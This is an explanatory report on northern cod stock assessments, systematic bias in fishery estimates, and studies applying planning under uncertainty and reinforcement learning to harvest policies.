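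The slow recovery is better evidence that conditions had changed. Without fishing, the model stock would grow from 100 to 500 in only about six years. Northern cod, however, remained scarce through the 1990s and grew substantially only between 2010 and 2016, although fishing mortality had been below 0.05 since 2004. Natural mortality has averaged 0.47 since 1995, enough to kill 37% of the older fish each year.

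*Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* (Regular, 2025) found no sign of depensation. Even at the lowest recorded stock size, each spawner produced young at a normal rate. Regular considers the shortage of capelin the biggest obstacle to growth, and found no evidence that seals were preventing adult cod from recovering.

### A new threshold and the end of the moratorium

Canada classes its fish stocks as critical, cautious or healthy. The boundary between critical and cautious is the limit reference point, below which the stock is suffering serious harm. From 2010, the limit for northern cod was the average spawning biomass of the 1980s, the last period with reasonable numbers of young fish. (Spawning biomass is the total weight of mature fish.)

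In October 2023 a scientific review extended the assessment back to 1954 and changed the limit to 40% of the spawning biomass that produces maximum sustainable yield (MSY). Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) put the 2021 stock at 1.16 times the new limit, with a 29% chance that it was below the limit. The stock was therefore classed as cautious, after decades of being classed as critical.

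Regular had recommended keeping a limit based on the production of young fish rather than one based on maximum sustainable yield (MSY). An MSY calculation assumes constant conditions, but the cod's growth, age at maturity and death rate have all changed since 1954. Averaging over different years changed the estimate of the biomass that produces MSY by about 1 million tonnes. Different assumptions about natural mortality changed the MSY-based limit by about 260,000 tonnes, compared with 48,000 for Regular's preferred limit. The argument for the MSY-based limit is that it accounts for how well adults grow and survive, as well as how many young they produce.

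The government ended the moratorium in June 2024 with a commercial quota of about 18,000 tonnes. Officials had advised against it, according to National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery*, while political advisers argued that reopening would be "politically a victory". Saving Seafood (2024) reports that officials also opposed higher quotas and the return of offshore boats, but had assured the minister that ending the moratorium and raising the quota would be legal. As in 1989, the government accepted more risk than advised, though with a far smaller quota.

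### The disputed recovery

A year later the government more than doubled the quota, to 38,000 tonnes. It explained in *Contributing to a stronger economy for Newfoundland and Labrador* (Government of Canada, 2025) that the stock had been stable since 2017 and was larger than the 2024 assessment had indicated. In other words, only the estimate of the stock had risen. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) gave a 59% chance that the stock would decline by 2028 with no fishing, and a 71% chance if total removals reached 42,634 tonnes a year.

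The next assessment gave a better outlook for the stock but lower estimates of its past size. The table shows the estimated spawning biomass at the start of each year, in thousands of tonnes.

| Year | 2025 assessment | 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 541 | 284 |
| 2023 | 496 | 291 |
| 2024 | 444 | 338 |
| 2025 | 524 | 449 |
| 2026 | – | 542 |

The newer estimate for 2022 is 48% lower than the older one, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Such an interval shows the uncertainty within one version of a model and may not reflect errors in the model or its data.

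Much of the difference comes from tagging data. Scientists release tagged cod and use the number that fishers return to estimate fishing mortality. Catches had risen but tag returns had not, which could mean that boats were taking only a small part of a large stock, or that fishers had become less likely to report tags. Because the tagging data conflicted with the surveys and reported catches, scientists left out all tagging data from 2020 onwards. This made the estimates more stable, but the department still doesn't know why returns stayed low, and calls the exclusion an interim measure.

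The 2026 assessment classed the stock as healthy, with a 70% probability, for the first time since the moratorium began. The healthy zone has a new boundary, set at 80% of the biomass that produces maximum sustainable yield, or twice the limit reference point. The 2025 assessment had put the stock at 2.02 times the limit, so it would also have been just inside the healthy zone under the new boundary.

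Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) attributes the new label largely to changed thresholds and revised estimates, and notes that a few years ago scientists considered the same amount of fish critically depleted. The department partly agrees, acknowledging that the stock's apparent status has tended to improve more than the change in biomass supports. But its latest estimates show that part of the improvement reflects real growth in 2025.

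In June 2026 the government raised the commercial quota again, to 59,000 tonnes. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) gives the total harvest rate as 12%. The fishers' union called the increase "very sustainable", according to VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026). Tyler Eddy, a scientist at Memorial University, told Forward that the quota should not affect the stock's health, and that a common international standard allows a harvest of about 20%.

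Conservation groups disagreed. Oceans North (2026) had recommended holding total removals, which include recreational and foreign catches, at 42,867 tonnes until the stock had grown for longer. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) put the new total above 65,000 tonnes. In the department's projections, the stock has a 36% chance of being smaller in 2029 than in 2026 if removals stay at 42,867 tonnes a year, a 44% chance if they rise to 64,301, and a 21% chance with no fishing. Even at the higher level of removals, the chance of the stock returning to the critical zone by 2029 is only 5%.

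Those projections depend on the 2026 estimate of 542,000 tonnes. If that estimate is too high by the same proportion as the previous assessment's figure for 2025, removals of 65,000 tonnes would take 14% of the spawning stock instead of 12%. If the error is as large as the one for 2022, they would take about 23%. That is still less than the harvest rate of the 1980s, but cod have been less productive since then. Surplus growth was close to zero from 2017 to 2024, and a stock that isn't growing can't sustain a harvest of even 12%. The new quota therefore depends on the better conditions of 2025 lasting.

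## Bias and uncertainty in modern stock estimates

Between the 2025 and 2026 assessments, Canadian scientists lowered their estimate of the 2022 northern cod stock by almost half. They had much longer survey records and better models than the scientists who misjudged the same stock in the 1980s. Few revisions are that large, but errors in modern estimates are common, and overestimates seem to occur most often for depleted stocks, where they do the most harm.

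### Original and revised estimates

Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, collected 986 assessments of 230 stocks. They compared each older assessment's estimate for its final year, the number managers have when they set a quota, with the most recent assessment's estimate for the same year. To put all stocks on one scale, they expressed each estimate as a fraction of the stock's highest recorded spawning biomass. They counted a stock as overfished below 40% and collapsed below 10%.

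The original estimates were too high for 152 stocks and too low for 77. On average they were 11.5% too high. Half were between 0.90 and 1.32 times the later estimates, and 8.5% were more than double. For Pacific cod in the Gulf of Alaska, two consecutive assessments gave estimates for the same year that differed by a factor of about 1.5, far more than either assessment's reported uncertainty range.

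The direction of the error depended on the state of the stock. With 14 years of hindsight, estimates for collapsed stocks had halved, while those for healthy stocks had risen by 23%. If similar errors affect the latest assessments, 24 of the 230 stocks have collapsed, rather than the 13 those assessments indicate. Overestimates were also larger where the sea was warming quickly and where the data covered fewer years. Edgar and colleagues found no sign that recent assessments were less biased than older ones.

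Stock estimates are usually most inflated for the final year, so a flat trend can look like growth. Edgar and colleagues call this a phantom recovery. *Fisheries Research Overestimates Fish Stocks* (2024), from the German ocean research centre GEOMAR, describes two in North Sea sole, in 2018 and 2021. Each time, mistaken advice kept catches high and prevented a real recovery.

### Objections to the comparison

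A later estimate uses more data but is still uncertain. Steven Cadrin, who has worked on stock assessments for decades, called the findings "invalid" in a news story republished by Saving Seafood, partly because the newest assessments may be just as wrong as the old ones.

Sorting stocks by their latest assessment also creates some of the pattern. Suppose a stock's true size is 400 and two assessments miss it by chance, one at 300 and the other at 500. If the later estimate is 300, the stock looks more depleted and the earlier estimate looks too high, while if the order is reversed, the stock looks healthier and the earlier estimate looks too low. Random errors would therefore make scientists appear to overestimate depleted stocks and underestimate healthy ones. Edgar and colleagues got similar results when they sorted stocks by their status five years earlier, but if that status also came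 from the latest assessment, the problem remains.

Random errors would push about as many estimates up as down, so they can't explain the 11.5% average across all 230 stocks. That makes this figure better supported than the twofold error for collapsed stocks, though it could still be wrong if newer models are systematically too pessimistic.

Ray Hilborn objected that many managers already look for past errors and correct for them. His objection is compatible with the findings, because Edgar and colleagues compared biomass estimates, not quotas, and a manager can lower a quota without changing the published estimate. Pew, a foundation that funded two of the study's authors as fellows, acknowledges in *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* (2025) that scientists disagree about how common the bias is.

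### Evidence of recovery

Hilborn and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2020. They found that scientifically assessed stocks, which supply about half of the world's marine catch, were growing on average and had reached their target sizes. Regions with less developed management had about three times the harvest rate and half the abundance. The comparison doesn't prove that management caused the difference, because assessed stocks are mostly in rich countries. *Fish populations around the world are improving*, from Sustainable Fisheries UW at the University of Washington, where Hilborn works, notes that many countries lack the money and scientists for assessments.

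The evidence of recovery comes from the same kind of estimate that Edgar and colleagues question. In the latest assessments of their 230 stocks, average biomass fell from 50% of its historical peak in 1980 to 35% in 2006, then rose to 47% in 2017. But assessments completed more than eight years before the latest ones had shown a recovery to 48% by 2007, which later data did not confirm. Some of that gap may come from the older and newer averages covering different sets of stocks.

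After a correction of average size, the estimates would still show a recent recovery. If the 2017 figure is 11.5% too high, the true average is about 42%, still above the low of 35%. But stocks already in good condition account for the rise, while overfished stocks stayed low on average. Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021), in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, likewise argue that the conclusion depends on how researchers average very different stocks. If one stock is at 180% of its target and another is at 20%, their average is on target, although one is badly depleted.

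*Demographics and recovery potential of exploited marine teleosts* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Its 77 stocks shrank in 56.8% of years, although quotas often aim for no more than a 50% chance of decline. Overestimates of stock size would produce this result, but so would the biology of species that have a few very good breeding years and many poor ones. Careful management has probably helped many stocks recover, but a reported recovery in a depleted stock needs evidence other than the last two years of its assessment.

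### Retrospective bias

In many stock assessments, each update revises the estimates for recent years in the same direction, which scientists call retrospective bias. If the errors were random, new data would raise some past estimates and lower others.

Stock estimates can be wrong in the same direction year after year when a model treats something as constant that has changed. Suppose the model assumes a natural mortality rate of 0.2, at which 18% of fish die each year, but the real rate has risen to 0.4, at which 33% die. After one year the model overstates the number of surviving fish by 22%, and after two years by 49%. Later surveys find fewer fish than the model predicted, so it lowers its estimates for those years. But it applies the same wrong rate to the current fish, so the newest estimate is too high again. An increase in unreported catches can have the same effect.

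Scientists test for this by removing the latest year of data, running the model again and comparing the two estimates for the last remaining year. They repeat the test with two years removed, then three, and so on. The average relative difference is Mohn's rho, after the Canadian scientist Robert Mohn:

ρ = average of (estimate from shortened data − estimate from full data) / estimate from full data

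If ρ is 0.25, the newest estimate is probably about 25% too high, and dividing it by 1.25 corrects the bias. This works only if the bias continues at the same rate, and the test can't detect an error that affects every version of the estimate equally.

In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary published with the study by Edgar and colleagues, Froese and Pauly (2024) argue that standard models overstate how productive a depleted stock is. They recommend simpler models and quotas based on the lower end of the uncertainty range. They also state that 29% of the stocks that the FAO classes as "maximally sustainably fished" are really overfished, but the study doesn't report this. The study's 29% figure is the increase in the number of stocks below a fifth of their peak biomass, from 41 to 53.

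Simpler methods can also do worse. In *Data-rich but model-resistant*, Legault, Wiedenmann and colleagues (2023) tested methods that need little data as replacements for detailed assessments that had failed because of retrospective bias. Several caused frequent and severe overfishing, and the detailed assessment, once corrected for its past bias, did better than a number of the alternatives. These results don't rule out the particular models that Froese and Pauly favour.

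### What bias does to a sound rule

Suppose the manager of the model stock wants to leave 500 in the water every year, a policy of constant escapement, but every estimate is 25% too high. If the true stock is x, the manager sees 1.25x and takes everything above 500:

catch = 1.25x − 500

escapement = x − catch = 500 − 0.25x

The escapement s grows to x = s + G(s) by the next year. Solving the two equations together gives an escapement of about 381, which grows to 475 and allows a catch of 94 a year, about 6% below the maximum of 100. The loss is small because the error in tonnes is smaller for a smaller stock, so the excess catch shrinks as the stock declines.

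But the manager is unlikely to notice the error. An escapement of 500 should grow to 600 by the next year, and the biased estimate for that year is 594. An AI agent that checked its forecasts against these estimates would find the forecasts accurate to within about 1%, although the stock was a fifth smaller than the agent believed.

The same bias affects other stocks differently. The table compares the model stock with one that grows by at most 5% a year, and with a version of the model stock that shrinks even without fishing once it falls below 100. The last column shows how many closed seasons the stock needs to recover to 500 after the manager discovers the error.

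| Stock | Escapement with 25% bias | Yearly catch | Catch lost | Closed seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model stock | 381 | 94 | 6% | 1 |
| Slow-growing stock | 398 | 12 | 4% | 8 |
| Model stock with a threshold | 389 | 56 | 16% | 1 |

For the slow-growing stock, the main problem is slow recovery. In the first year of the bias, its manager takes 141 instead of 12.5, an excess of about ten years' growth. The manager of the model stock takes 250 instead of 100, an excess of only a year and a half's growth. The bias hardly reduces the slow stock's steady catch in the long run, but one year's mistake takes most of a decade to repair.

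With a threshold, the stock loses a larger share of its growth as it shrinks, so the yearly loss is almost three times as large. A fixed quota makes the bias even more dangerous. For example, a quota of 40 depletes a stock with a threshold from any size below about 290. If the true stock is 250, a biased estimate of 312 makes it look safe. The estimate would take three years to fall below 290, and by then the stock would have fallen to 221 and could support a quota of only about 26.

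The twofold error that Edgar and colleagues found for collapsed stocks would do much more damage. Suppose the model stock has fallen to 300 and the manager, who estimates it at 600, takes 100. From then on, the escapement varies between about 175 and 250, and the catch averages roughly a third less than the maximum. The manager believes that at least 465 remain after every season, so the stock always seems to be at or near its target.

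### Planning over a range of stock sizes

A manager who acts on a best estimate sets the catch as if the most likely stock size were the true one. The alternative is to assign a probability to each possible size and choose the catch that gives the best average result across all of them. Williams and Brown (2022), in *Partial observability and management of ecological systems*, call this set of probabilities a belief state, which the manager updates after every observation.

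Suppose a manager forecasts a stock of 600, with a typical error of 100, and a survey then estimates 900, with a typical error of 200. A manager who trusts the survey alone and aims to leave 500 takes 400, which leaves only 200 if the stock is 600. Under Bayes' rule, with normally distributed errors, the forecast gets four times the weight of the survey because its typical error is half as large. The combined estimate is 660, with a typical error of about 90. Taking 160 to leave 500 would be reasonable, but the manager would also work out what each possible catch would do if the stock were larger or smaller than 660.

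In *Fishery Management Under Multiple Uncertainty*, Sethi, Costello and colleagues (2004) calculated how much this kind of planning is worth. Their simulated stock has a carrying capacity of 100 and a growth rate of 1. The stock's growth, the measurement of the stock, and how closely boats follow the quota all vary at random. A small error is up to 10% in either direction, and a large one up to 50%. The manager sees one measurement a year and knows how unreliable it is. The table shows the discounted profit over 50 years, with the chance of extinction in brackets, for the best possible rule and the best constant-escapement rule.

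| Large errors in | Best rule | Best constant escapement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 502 (0%) | 502 (0%) |
| Growth | 502 (0%) | 500 (0%) |
| Following the quota | 490 (0%) | 490 (0%) |
| Measurement | 439 (0%) | 417 (2%) |
| All three | 433 (0%) | 306 (57%) |

Constant escapement does well until large errors combine. When all three errors are large, the best constant-escapement policy aims to leave 69 in the water. If the measured stock is 150, the quota is 81, but the true stock could be only 100. Boats that exceed the quota by half would then take every fish. Aiming to leave 75, as earlier researchers had proposed, still gives a 43% chance of extinction and earns slightly less profit than aiming for 69.

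A very high measurement is probably too high, so the best rule leaves more fish when the measured stock is larger. At low measurements, it is less cautious than the rule for a perfectly known stock, which keeps the fishery closed up to 47.5. When measurement error is the only large uncertainty, the best rule allows some fishing once the measured stock exceeds about 30, because a measurement of 45, for example, may come from a stock of 60, which is large enough to fish.

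The 57% figure probably overstates the danger in a real fishery. The simulated manager uses only the latest measurement, whereas real assessors combine many years of data and would rarely accept an impossible jump. When every error was small, planning over the range gained nothing.

Milad Memarzadeh and Carl Boettiger applied the idea to real stocks. According to Williams and Brown, the two found that harvest rules assuming perfect measurements could cause a collapse, as happened to Argentine hake. With Greg Britten and Boris Worm, they then compared methods across 109 fish populations. They projected that 55% of stocks would recover by mid-century under current practices and 85% under a method from robotics that plans over belief states. There are infinitely many belief states, so the method calculates good decisions for a sample of them and uses those to approximate the rest.

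In *Artificial Intelligence Helps Manage Global Fisheries* (2019), Britten told Hill that most of the gain came from avoiding catastrophic collapses, and that the algorithm had in effect "re-discovered the 'precautionary principle'". Both percentages are forecasts from population models fitted to past abundance estimates, so they may have the same bias as those estimates. The gap would also be smaller for managers who already lower their quotas to allow for error.

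Planning over a range of stock sizes helps only if the range includes the true one. Sethi's manager faces errors that average out and knows how large they can be. In the example with a steady 25% bias, the forecast of 600 and the estimate of 594 agree, so a manager using Bayes' rule would become more confident in a stock size near 600 when the real size was 475. The manager's belief state would have to include the possibility of a lasting bias, and detecting that bias would require independent evidence, such as a survey with different methods. Edgar and colleagues suggest having a separate "red team" build pessimistic versions of an assessment.

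### The Bering Sea snow crab

Even an accurate count can mislead if the conditions that produced past growth have changed. In 2018, surveys found very large numbers of young snow crab in the eastern Bering Sea, off Alaska, and managers could reasonably expect good catches once those crab grew up. Instead, more than 10 billion crab disappeared, and by 2021 the population was at a record low. Cody Szuwalski and colleagues reported this in *Science* in 2023 and linked the loss to a marine heatwave in 2018 and 2019.

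The proposed explanation is starvation. Snow crab live in very cold water, and their energy needs nearly double when the water warms from 0 to 3 °C. The heatwave also shrank the area of cold water, so an unusually large number of crab had to find more food in less space. Crab caught during the heatwave were in poor condition, which fits this explanation. Some crab may have moved out of the survey area, but surveys farther north found far too few to explain the loss.

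Managers learned of the collapse late. Scientists cancelled the 2020 survey because of the pandemic, and the quota for the 2020–21 season rose by about a third, to 45 million pounds. After the 2021 survey, managers cut the quota to 5.6 million pounds, and they closed the fishery for the next two seasons. It reopened in 2024 with a small quota.

Fishing was not the main cause. Crews keep only large males, and a quota of 45 million pounds amounts to fewer than 50 million crab, less than 1% of the number that disappeared. A lower quota would have left more adult males in the water but not prevented the deaths. The assessment model failed mainly in its forecast, because the earlier survey data contained no sign that so many crab could die within a few years.

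After such an event, managers have to decide whether the old target still makes sense. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* describes two options: changing the target as the stock's productivity changes, or keeping a fixed rule that already lowers the catch when biomass falls. It is unclear which option works better under which conditions.

Suppose warming may have cut the model stock's carrying capacity from 1,000 to 600 thousand tonnes, which would lower the best escapement from 500 to 300. If the change is lasting and the manager keeps the target at 500, the yearly catch is 33 instead of a possible 60. If the change was temporary and the manager lowers the target to 300, the catch is 84 instead of 100. Lowering the target therefore risks a smaller loss of catch (16 rather than 27), but if the change was temporary, it leaves 200,000 fewer tonnes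 of fish in the water as a buffer against the next heatwave.

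## Harvest policies learned by reinforcement learning

For a single stock with a known growth curve, mathematicians can calculate the best harvest policy exactly. The calculation becomes impractical when a simulated fishery has several species, many age classes or noisy surveys, because the number of possible situations multiplies. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error in a simulator, without working through every situation.

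### How a program learns to harvest

Suppose the simulator contains the model stock. The program observes a stock of 600, its policy sets a harvest rate of 20%, and the boats take 120. That catch is the year's reward. The remaining 480 grow to 580, which the program observes the next year. An episode is a series of such years. When it ends, the simulator resets the stock and starts a new episode.

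The policy is usually a neural network, a formula that turns an observation into a harvest rate using thousands of adjustable numbers. The numbers start random. During training, the program varies its choices, compares the discounted reward that followed each one with the reward it had predicted, and adjusts the numbers to make choices that did better than predicted more likely. Researchers then stop adjusting the numbers and score the policy on new episodes.

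Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023), in *Pretty Darn Good Control*, used episodes of 200 years, and training took at most an hour on two graphics processors. The reward was the yearly catch. If any species fell to 5% of a typical carrying capacity, the episode ended with a penalty of 100/t, where t was the year. The penalty was therefore 10 for a collapse in year 10 but only 0.5 for one in year 200. On a scale where each fished species has a carrying capacity of 1, fishing out two species just before the end could have brought in a catch of more than 0.5. The policy couldn't learn to do this, however, because it observed the stocks but not the year.

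### A check against the known optimum

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues in Carl Boettiger's group at the University of California, Berkeley, first tested reinforcement learning on a problem with a known answer. They used the TD3 algorithm to train a policy on a single stock with random growth, for which the best policy is to leave half the carrying capacity in the water every year. Over 100 simulated runs, the trained policy earned a reward indistinguishable from the optimum. It kept the stock slightly larger than necessary, and its quotas were furthest from the optimum at very large stock sizes, which the simulations rarely reached.

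The group also compared the policy's quotas with the actual catches of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014. The policy would have set each year's quota below the actual catch and eventually closed the fishery. Nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered. Ordinary constant escapement would also have closed a fishery on a depleted stock.

Matching a known optimum is a useful check on reinforcement learning, but managers could already calculate that optimum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) found that exact methods generally match or beat reinforcement learning wherever researchers can compute them. Learning algorithms can also settle on a poor policy without any sign of failure.

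### Four simulated fisheries

The 2023 study then examined problems without a known solution. It compared trained policies with two simple rules, constant escapement and a constant harvest rate, each tuned by testing a grid of settings.

| Simulated fishery | Result |
|---|---|
| One species close to a tipping point | Trained policy matched constant escapement, and the constant rate did considerably worse |
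| Three species, one fished | All three did about equally well |
| Three species, two fished | Trained policy did best, followed by the constant rate |
| The same, with one species' growth rate halving over 100 years | Trained policy did best, followed by the constant rate |

In the last two fisheries, a predator eats both fished species, and the predator was the species that came close to extinction in most cases. The trained policy resembled constant escapement, except that it left more fish when the predator was scarce. A constant harvest rate could also prevent most collapses, but only if the manager set it well below the most profitable rate and gave up a considerable part of the catch.

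The trained policy therefore had more information than the simple rules, as well as more flexibility. It observed all three species, while each simple rule responded only to the species it was harvesting. A fairer test would include a simple rule that raises the escapement target when predators are scarce. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues also assumed that managers measure every stock perfectly and that boats follow the quota exactly. In Sethi's simulations, constant escapement performed much worse when these conditions failed.

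The team varied its chosen parameters at random, typically by up to about 20%, to check whether the advantage depended on them. The trained policies still beat constant escapement. But the team trained a new policy for each set of parameters, so the check does not show how a policy performs when the simulator it was trained in is wrong.

### Walleye in Alberta

*Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025, first released in 2024) added measurement error and a more realistic life cycle. It simulated walleye, a fish that anglers catch in Alberta's lakes. The population had 20 age classes, and in 2.5% of years it produced 10 to 30 times the usual number of young. Surveys had a typical error of 10%.

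The team compared five policies under three objectives: the total catch, a score that favours steady catches, and the catch of old trophy fish only. Canada's default rule forbids fishing below one biomass threshold and allows the full harvest rate above a higher one. The tuned version has the same form but better parameter values. The table shows average scores over 1,000 simulated years.

| Policy | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
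|---|---|---|---|
| Constant harvest rate | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canada's default rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Default rule, tuned | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Network that sees biomass | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Network that sees biomass and mean fish weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

Tuning three numbers in the existing rule increased total catch by about 11%, and a neural network gave no further improvement. When the goal was steady catches, even a constant harvest rate did about as well as any other policy.

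The network outperformed the simple rules only on the trophy objective, by about 30%, and only when its inputs included the mean weight of the fish. After a large year class appeared, that policy stopped fishing until those fish were 8 to 15 years old, then took as much as 75% of the vulnerable fish in a year. A network given only biomass did no better than a constant harvest rate. None of the simple rules used mean weight, so the study does not show whether a rule of waiting until the fish are large would have captured most of the gain.

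The optimisation also seems to have missed the best policy in some cases. The network with two observations could have matched the other network on steady catches by ignoring fish weight, but it scored 391 and the other scored 402. The tuned rule can imitate a constant rate almost exactly, but it scored 89 for trophy fish, compared with 96 for the constant rate. Both gaps are too large to be chance differences between the 500 test episodes.

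### When the optimal policy risks collapse

Better training doesn't help if the objective favours a policy that risks collapse. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018), in *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, studied this in a model small enough to solve by hand. The environment is either healthy or collapsed. In the healthy state, a cautious policy earns a modest income with no risk of collapse, while a risky policy earns more but has a probability *a* of causing collapse each year. A collapsed environment earns nothing and has a probability *b* of recovering each year, provided the manager reduces the pressure on it.

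The model judges each policy by three standards. A policy is optimal if it has the highest discounted value. It is sustainable if its value stays above a chosen minimum in every state that it eventually visits, and safe if it never leads to the collapsed state. Let L be the cautious income and M the minimum acceptable value, both as fractions of the risky income. The risky policy is optimal but neither sustainable nor safe when

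L < (1 − a)(1 − γ(1 − b)) / D

M > (1 − a)bγ / D

where D = 1 − γ(1 − a − b), and γ is the discount factor for one year. The first condition means that risky fishing is worth more than cautious fishing. The second means that, once the stock has collapsed, the income expected after recovery is too small or too distant to be acceptable.

Barfuss and colleagues assumed that fisheries take about 20 years to collapse and 50 years to recover, which gives a = 1/21 and b = 1/51. Suppose risky fishing earns 100 a year, cautious fishing earns 50, and the minimum acceptable value is 30. The table shows each discounted income stream as the constant yearly income that would be worth the same.

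| γ | Risky policy, healthy stock | Risky policy, collapsed stock | Cautious policy, healthy stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 57 | 16 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 37 | 24 | 50 |
| 1 | 28 | 28 | 50 |

At γ = 0.95 the risky policy is optimal, although it leaves the stock collapsed in about 71% of years in the long run. The cautious policy becomes optimal once γ exceeds about 0.968, which corresponds to a discount rate of 3.3% a year. A designer could also keep γ at 0.95 and subtract a penalty for each collapse. In this example, a penalty above about 260, or 2.6 years of risky income, would make the cautious policy optimal.

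Removing discounting (γ = 1) solves only part of the problem. The risky policy is still unsafe, and it is still optimal if cautious fishing earns less than 28. But without discounting, an optimal policy can be unsustainable only if the cautious policy is too, because both are judged by their long-run average income.

Barfuss and colleagues also varied all five parameters evenly between 0 and 1. Of the eight combinations of the three standards, "optimal but neither sustainable nor safe" was the third most common, and the most common among those in which the standards disagreed. Real fisheries' parameters are not spread evenly, so this doesn't show that the combination is common among them. The result for fisheries depended too much on the uncertain incomes and discount factor to determine which combination applies.

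The model also leaves out any warning of a collapse. A real manager can often see a stock shrinking and reduce the catch before the stock reaches a threshold, so a policy with more than two options might earn most of the risky option's income at much lower risk. The two-state model is more realistic where surveys can't detect the decline in time.

### Several learners on one stock

When several programs learn to harvest the same stock, each can gain by taking fish that the others could have caught. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and their colleagues studied such groups of independent learners and linked the sustainability of the resource to inequality and to the exclusion of some agents from it.

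*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) proposes a way for identical agents to avoid the conflict. It builds on Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for every combination of stock size and catch. A Kant-Q agent updates its table only when all the agents happen to choose the same catch, so it learns which catch would be best if everyone took it, but not what it could gain by taking more than the others.

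The researchers tested the method on a version of the fishery in GovSim, a benchmark for language models. The fish left in the lake double every month, up to a limit of 20 tonnes per agent. The best common policy is for each agent to take 10 tonnes a month from a full lake, which gives each agent 120 tonnes in a year. The researchers used value iteration to calculate this policy exactly from the rules of the game, then compared the learned policies with it. In team learning, each agent's reward was the group's average catch.

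| Method | Months survived, 5 agents | Tonnes per agent, 5 agents | Months survived, 200 agents | Tonnes per agent, 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 12 | 120 | 12 | 120 |
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 | 120 | 12 | 120 |
| Kant-Q, separate exploration | 5.4 | 50 | 1 | 20 |
| Team learning, 10% random choices | 12 | 113 | 1 | 20 |
| Team learning, 50% random choices | 12 | 2 | 5.4 | 48 |
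| Independent Q-learning | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

Kant-Q matched the exact solution only with shared exploration, in which all agents use the same random numbers and so always try the same catch. When five agents explored separately, the chance that all five would try a given catch that none currently favoured was about one in a million, so they almost never updated their tables.

Shared exploration makes the agents behave like one manager during training, so they never face a commons problem. The algorithm only has to learn how to manage a single stock with 11 possible sizes and eight possible catches. It isn't given the rules of the fishery, but every agent must run Kant-Q and have the same options and preferences. The method would fail if one agent always overfished, because the others could neither detect nor punish it.

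Team learning failed for a different reason. The agents learned to compensate for their own random catches, which stopped when training ended. The eight permitted catches average about 21 tonnes, so agents that choose at random half the time each take about 10.6 tonnes from those choices alone, more than the lake can replace. The best deliberate choice is then to take nothing, and the five agents hardly fished at all after training. With 30% random choices, a deliberate catch of about 5.2 tonnes would bring the average to 10, and the trained agents requested 5.2.

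Even the best team-trained group of five, whose agents caught an average of 113 tonnes each, divided the catch unequally. A reward based on the average catch does not depend on how the agents divide it.

### A trained allocator for human players

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that divided a resource among people in groups of four. Each group shared a pool of up to 200 units. Every round, the program offered each player part of the pool. Players kept what they wanted and returned the rest, which grew by 40% before rejoining the pool. If everyone kept 29% of each offer, the pool could last indefinitely.

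The team first trained neural networks to imitate people who had played the game, then trained the allocator on these virtual players to maximise the total amount players kept. It tested the trained allocator on new human groups, with 40 groups for each method and 40 rounds per game.

Equal offers encouraged players to return little, and only 5% of pools survived. When offers were proportional to each player's last contribution, 60% of pools survived, but none still had all four players taking part, because anyone who returned nothing received nothing from then on. Under the trained allocator, 65% survived, and just over half of those still had all four players. Players also kept about 150% more in total than under proportional offers, and shared it more equally.

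The allocator therefore improved on proportional offers mainly by keeping more players in the game, not by making the pool last longer. When players returned too little, it typically excluded them for one to five rounds, then brought them back with a generous offer. It also divided its offers more equally when the pool was large.

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitated this behaviour. The rule mixes equal and proportional offers, and the weight on equal offers is (R/200)^22, where R is the size of the pool. At a pool of 180 the weight is only 10%, so offers depend mostly on contributions until the pool is almost full. In a second experiment, players kept about as much under this rule as under the trained allocator, and shared it more equally. A retrained allocator later earned slightly more than the rule, but again with more inequality.

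Players preferred the simple rule and rated it as fairer. However, the researchers had told them how the rule worked but described only the allocator's general aim, so players may have preferred the rule partly because it was better explained.

The allocator addressed people's incentives but didn't have to estimate the stock, because it was given the exact size of the pool. Players also couldn't take more than it offered. Many fisheries lack both conditions. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the question to networks in which each participant is also a local resource pool and exchanges resources only with its neighbours.

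### What a policy inherits from its designer

Researchers call many of these algorithms model-free because the program is never given the equation for the stock's growth. But the simulator uses that equation, so the program learns a policy that suits it. If designers use a Beverton-Holt simulator for a stock that follows the hockey-stick model, even a well-trained policy will usually leave too few fish, just as a manager using the wrong formula would. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues suggest training a single policy across many growth models, which would take much more computing. Even then, the training would not cover any kind of growth that the designers had left out.

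The reward determines which losses a policy allows. In a second experiment by Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, a program could pay to slow the decline of an ecosystem near a tipping point. The trained policy spent heavily at first, and by about the 200th step it had earned more than a policy of constant effort. In 3 of 100 runs, though, the ecosystem deteriorated so far that the policy stopped paying to rescue it. This was consistent with its reward, which included rescue costs and future benefits but no minimum condition for the ecosystem.

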